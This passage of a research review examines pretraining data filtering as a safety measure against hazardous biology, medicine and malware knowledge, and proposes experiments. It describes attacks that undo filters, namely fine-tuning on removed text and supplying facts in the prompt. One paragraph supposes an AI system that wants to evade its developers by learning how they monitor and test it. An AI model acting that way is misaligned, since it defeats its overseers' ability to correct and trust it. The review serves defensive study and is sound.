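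If the explanation is right, the probes may have detected unfamiliar words rather than medicine. Another experiment supports this, in which Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The probes did much worse in models with token filtering than in the unfiltered model or the one with document filtering. Yet they did about equally well in all the models at telling either subject from non-medical text. Both subjects would be unfamiliar to a model that had learned about neither, which would make them harder to tell from each other but not from non-medical text.

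Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects. They tested this only on their smallest models, with 61 million weights. Small models with token filtering were also worse at telling medical from non-medical tokens, but that weakness faded with size, so the lack of fine-grained control might fade too.

### Fine control within a dangerous field

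A developer may want a model to refuse questions about making viruses more dangerous but answer questions about vaccines. Having hazardous knowledge may help the model do this. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, continued the pretraining of existing chat models on biology papers, with a special token in front of each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse hazardous questions, but to answer the same questions when the token came first. The finished model runs without the token, so it should refuse hazardous questions.

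They compared this with ordinary refusal training, which used the same refusals but no hazardous answers. After ordinary refusal training, Qwen2.5-14B refused 97 of 166 virology questions from a standard academic exam. The model that had also learned the hazardous answers refused 33, but it was a little less safe. It correctly answered 17.9% of hazardous questions, compared with 1.9% after ordinary refusal training.

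Lee, Han and Yun tested whether the knowledge itself made the difference by varying the share of correct answers in the hazardous training data from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones (rank correlation 0.54). This supports the graded version of the claim in a field of precise knowledge, at least for fine distinctions.

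But a model trained on wrong answers differs from an ignorant one, and the wrong answers may have blurred the line between hazardous and harmless questions in a way that filtering would not. All the models had gone through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model could learn the distinction from refusals alone. The method also requires the developer to keep the weights private, since the hazardous answers remain in the model.

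### Filtering out knowledge about biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on larger models and a more dangerous subject. A team led by Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two entries from a list of technical terms related to biological threats. It removed about 8% of documents in the main part of training and 9% in the last 50 billion tokens. A weaker version used a classifier to restore harmless documents in that last part.

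The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model can score 46% on the full test by always choosing the longest answer, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they measured the probability the model gave each answer by itself, without showing the options together. Random guessing scores 25% in both versions.

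| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the second version, filtering lowered the models' scores to roughly the level of guessing, with little effect on general knowledge. The unfiltered model didn't know much about the subject either, so these results don't show how well the filter would work on a model with expert knowledge.

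Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on the missing material, so the researchers tried this with up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The main result is that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier post-training methods. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations when it processes harmful text.

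Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. A filtered model with a search tool could likewise look up the missing facts. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using facts in the prompt, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with facts in the prompt.

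Circuit breaking made filtered models worse at using hazardous biology, even though pretraining had excluded most of it. But circuit breaking trains on examples of the harmful text, so the result suggests that a small amount of exposure after pretraining can be enough for control, not that a model needs none. The researchers did not train the models to follow instructions, so they couldn't repeat the refusal test from the medical experiment.

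### How long the ignorance lasts

Whether 300 million tokens is a lot depends on what limits an attacker. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computation. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost performance in the largest model, with 3 billion weights, cost about $80. Both figures assume that the attacker already has the right data. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the WMDP datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make, so collecting the data may be the bigger obstacle.

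Removing only some of the text about a subject may do little to reduce a model's knowledge of it. OpenAI reduced the amount of biological text in the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found that the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest.

Filtering seems to hold larger models back more, but its effects also seem easier to reverse in them. In the medical experiment, larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts but needed a smaller share of their pretraining data to catch up. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) offers an explanation for both trends. As a model improves, it gains more from examples of a skill beyond what it can learn from other text, so removing those examples sets it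 back further. But it has also learned more related skills, which help it acquire the missing one faster.

In one test, researchers removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. At first, 18% of the Rust programs it completed would compile, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. They then trained both models on unfiltered text for another 13% of the original number of tokens, after which the figures were 37% and 41%. By comparison, the attack on the models in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, or 0.055% of those models' pretraining.

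Marosi and Antal also show that a model can learn part of a concept without seeing any examples of it. They trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check, then tested them on positions from other games where a king had just been put in check for the first time in the game. The models ranked the move the player made highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks were clearly worse at recognising which moves the check made illegal. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning and probing may recover harmful capabilities from biology models trained on filtered data.

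A filtered model may therefore have formed a representation of the missing concept from related text, which makes the strict version of the claim even harder to test.

Developers can also use the removed documents to strengthen the filter. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on text without medical pages, but after every 50 steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of those pages. At about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to restore the model's performance, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering gives a model no explicit signal about how to behave on the missing subject. Their method provides one, as the warning labels did in the earlier experiments. It uses harmful text in pretraining, but trains the model to predict that text less well.

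### Tendencies and precise facts

*Deep Ignorance* suggests how to reconcile its results with those on toxicity and refusal, including the *Safety Pretraining* result for a model trained only on the safest pages. It proposes that exposure to harmful text helps with propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests. These require no precise knowledge, and a model can learn them from many kinds of text. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can remove the knowledge.

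The researchers present this as speculation, but later reviews make a similar distinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. To give a harmful answer, a model must both attempt the task and know enough to do it. Filtering out biology mainly affects what the model knows, while *Safety Pretraining* measured whether models attempt the task. A model could therefore become more willing to help with a weapon but less able to do so, which would be consistent with both studies. The medical experiment covers both knowledge and willingness, because it measured what the models knew and then trained them to refuse.

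Two results don't fit the proposal well. Filtering out stories about misbehaving AI systems made the models in *Alignment Pretraining* less likely to choose bad actions, even though choosing bad actions is a propensity. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, models that retained more hazardous knowledge also refused more precisely. The second result could still fit the proposal if models can refuse a whole field without exposure to it, but exposure helps them refuse only the harmful requests within it.

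Deception involves both a propensity to mislead people and knowledge of how to do it. Lies are too common in ordinary text to filter out, but an AI system that wanted to evade its developers would also benefit from precise facts, such as how they monitor its reasoning or design tests to tempt it into misbehaving. Those facts come from a limited number of papers and blog posts. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out such text and expect their results to extend to it, but they haven't tested this. They also expect their results to extend to filters aimed at a model's character, which seems at odds with their own explanation of why toxicity is different. Filtering might well remove facts about monitoring, but the text contains mostly ordinary words, so the subject might still be too familiar for the model to refuse easily.

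Persuasion fits neither category. A model can be persuasive without any tendency to manipulate people, and persuasion depends more on general skill than on precise facts. Advertisements, sermons, political speeches and opinion columns all teach it. Removing all of these from the training data would damage the model's writing, while removing only manuals on manipulation would leave most of the skill intact. Arguments for and against vaccination use much the same vocabulary, so how familiar a request looks wouldn't help a model decide which to refuse. Developers would probably have to teach the model to judge a request's purpose, and examples of manipulation might help.

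The two explanations differ most clearly on **malware**. An attacker needs some precise knowledge, such as how to exploit a particular flaw, so the proposal in *Deep Ignorance* implies that filtering should help. But malicious code uses the same commands as ordinary code, so the familiarity explanation gives no reason to expect easier refusals. Much of the skill is ordinary programming, which no developer would remove, and the Rust experiment suggests that a good programming model could relearn a missing part with fairly little training. Defenders need much of the same knowledge, since repairing a flaw requires understanding how an attacker could use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap among the open questions about filtering.

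### Separating the two explanations

Existing experiments can't easily tell these explanations apart, because medicine and virology involve both precise facts and distinctive words, while toxicity usually involves neither. The two could also both be true, since one concerns which abilities filtering removes and the other concerns why a filtered model still learns to refuse. Researchers could separate them by varying the vocabulary and the type of harm independently:

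| | Words rare outside the removed text | Words common in other text |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise facts** | Medicine in its usual terms | Medicine with each technical term replaced by an everyday word |
| **Tendency** | Insults in an invented slang | Insults in ordinary words |

For the top right case, researchers would first mark the medical passages and then replace the technical terms throughout the corpus, for example changing "catheter" to "ribbon". The text would contain the same medical facts, but a model trained without the marked passages would still learn the word "ribbon" from other pages. For each of the four cases, the researchers would train one model with the marked passages and one without, give both the same refusal training, and test them with questions in the matching vocabulary.

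If familiarity explains the medical result, filtering should make refusal easier in the left column, even for insults, but not in the right column. If the type of harm explains it, filtering should make refusal easier in the top row, whatever the vocabulary. The researchers should also measure how much fine-tuning restores the missing ability, since the proposal in *Deep Ignorance* is mainly about durable protection.

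An easier test would remove a harmless subject, such as astronomy, along with medicine, and then train the model to refuse only medical questions. If it also refused questions about Jupiter's moons, it would be reacting to unfamiliar words. Marosi and Antal have trained small models without astronomy, so the method is practical. For malware, the top right case matters most. If filtering doesn't make refusal easier to teach there, developers who remove hacking techniques from pretraining may get a model that has less knowledge of attacks but is no easier to train to refuse to help with them.
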